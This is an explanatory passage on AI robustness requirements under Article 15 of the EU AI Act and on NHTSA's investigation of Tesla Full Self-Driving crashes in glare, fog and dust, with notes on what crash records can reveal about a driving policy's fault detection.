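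Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It gives backup systems and fail-safe plans as examples of how to achieve this, and also requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. It sets no numerical threshold. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and changed how they apply to machinery, so a robot manufacturer needs to check the amended text to see whether and when Article 15 applies to it directly.

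### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Public records about sensor faults in deployed robots are scarce, but a US investigation of Tesla cars covers each step from a degraded image to a crash. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver.

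The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crash reports. When it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

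The driver has to take over when this system fails, so a late alert is nearly as bad as no alert. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before starting to brake.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator, NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. It probably wouldn't have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and both the original and updated versions of the detection software.

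On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several correspond to terms in the risk calculation.

| What the calculation needs | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | Monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode |
| Detection rate | Counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detection software |
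| Time available | Intervals from the first sight of the obstruction to its recognition, the alert and the system's disengagement |
| Success of the response | Research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene |

The letter also shows how a correct detection can fail to help if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested if drivers still noticed the alert. It also asked which updates had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had changed how often the software missed real hazards. These last questions concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults described above.

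A driver who trusts the system may not be ready to take over even after a clear alert. NHTSA asked Tesla whether a series of public statements matched the system's abilities. One was a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla uses a cabin camera to check the driver's attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

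Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about reducing false alarms. A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 shows the March upgrade as the latest step in this investigation, with no recall or closure since.

### What crash records can show about a policy

The nine crashes show that degraded vision, a missing or late warning and a collision can occur together on public roads. A developer could simulate conditions from these crashes, such as glare and airborne dust, and measure how often the policy loses track of the car ahead, how often the detector flags this, and how much time remains before a collision.

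The records don't provide a crash rate, which depends on how far the cars drove in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be about one per million kilometres if they drove 10 million kilometres in those conditions, but about one per 110 million if they drove a billion. That distance can't be estimated from the 3.2 million vehicles in the investigation, because owners may rarely or never have used FSD in fog. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

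Even an accurate crash rate would measure the car, its driver and the warning system together. A car could crash in fog because the images contained too little information, because the driving software reacted badly to images that contained enough, or because the driver had stopped paying attention. Human drivers also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need their crash rate in the same conditions.

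Recorded images can help separate these causes, but only partly. Engineers can replay the images from a crash through updated detection software to see whether it would have raised an alert earlier. They can't replay how the driver would have responded, and if the new software would have steered or braked differently, the later images no longer match what the cameras would have recorded. In that case, the replay has the same limitation as a saliency map.

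The software also changes while the evidence accumulates. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and the investigation covers several versions of both FSD and its detection system. A record collected over three years may describe driving software that few cars still run, whereas a fault test applies to one known set of weights. Crash records also omit the occasions when the cameras degraded and no crash followed. To estimate the detection rate in service, an operator has to log those occasions too, with the software version, the state of each sensor and the time of any alert.
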